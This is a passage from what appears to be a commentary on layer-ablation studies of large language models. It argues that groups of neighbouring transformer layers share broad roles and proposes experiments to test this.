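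Sun and colleagues conclude from the failure of the copies that middle layers perform different functions. They are probably right, but the comparison with skipping is weaker evidence than it seems. Running one layer many times adds similar vectors to the residual stream, which could push it far outside its normal range. This shift may have contributed to the copies' failure, along with the loss of the original layers' functions.

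Under most of the changes, scores fell fastest on GSM8K and ARC, and more slowly on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. When the layers all received the same input, performance declined gradually on every test except GSM8K. Layers that run in parallel cannot use one another's results, so a calculation that needs several steps in order should fail. Compounding errors in long answers could also explain the result for GSM8K, but not for ARC, which is a multiple-choice test.

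The streams of Llama-2-13B also fell into groups. The stream after layer 0 was distinct. Those after layers 1 to 3 resembled one another, as did those after the many middle layers, and the last one or two differed again. In larger models, the early and middle groups contained more layers. A layer's role therefore seems to depend more on its relative depth than on its number.

### Broad roles for groups of layers

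Groups of neighbouring layers may share broad roles, such as joining tokens into words or refining the prediction, while a single layer rarely has a role of its own. This would explain why removing one layer usually does little harm, why the harm grows so quickly when several neighbours are missing, and why middle layers can swap places. The results do not fit the view that each layer has its own job, or the view that layers are interchangeable. Researchers could test the shared-role explanation through its predictions.

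Moving a layer within its group should do less harm than moving it the same distance into another group. The swapping experiments suggest that it does, but they don't separate the effect of crossing a group boundary from the special importance of the first layer.

Double dissociations should also be easier to find between groups of layers than between single layers. Removing one middle layer should usually reduce performance slightly on many tasks, whereas disabling a whole group should affect some tasks much more than others. Researchers would need to replace the group's output with something better than zero to keep spoofing from producing the same pattern.

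Single critical layers in the middle or late part of a model, such as layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B or layers 15 and 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, are the hardest to reconcile with this position. Chance in training may have given these layers functions that any of their neighbours could have learned. In that case, two copies of a model trained on the same data from different random weights should have similar groups at similar depths, but different critical layers. If layer 23 were critical in both copies, something about the design or the data would be giving that depth a specific function.
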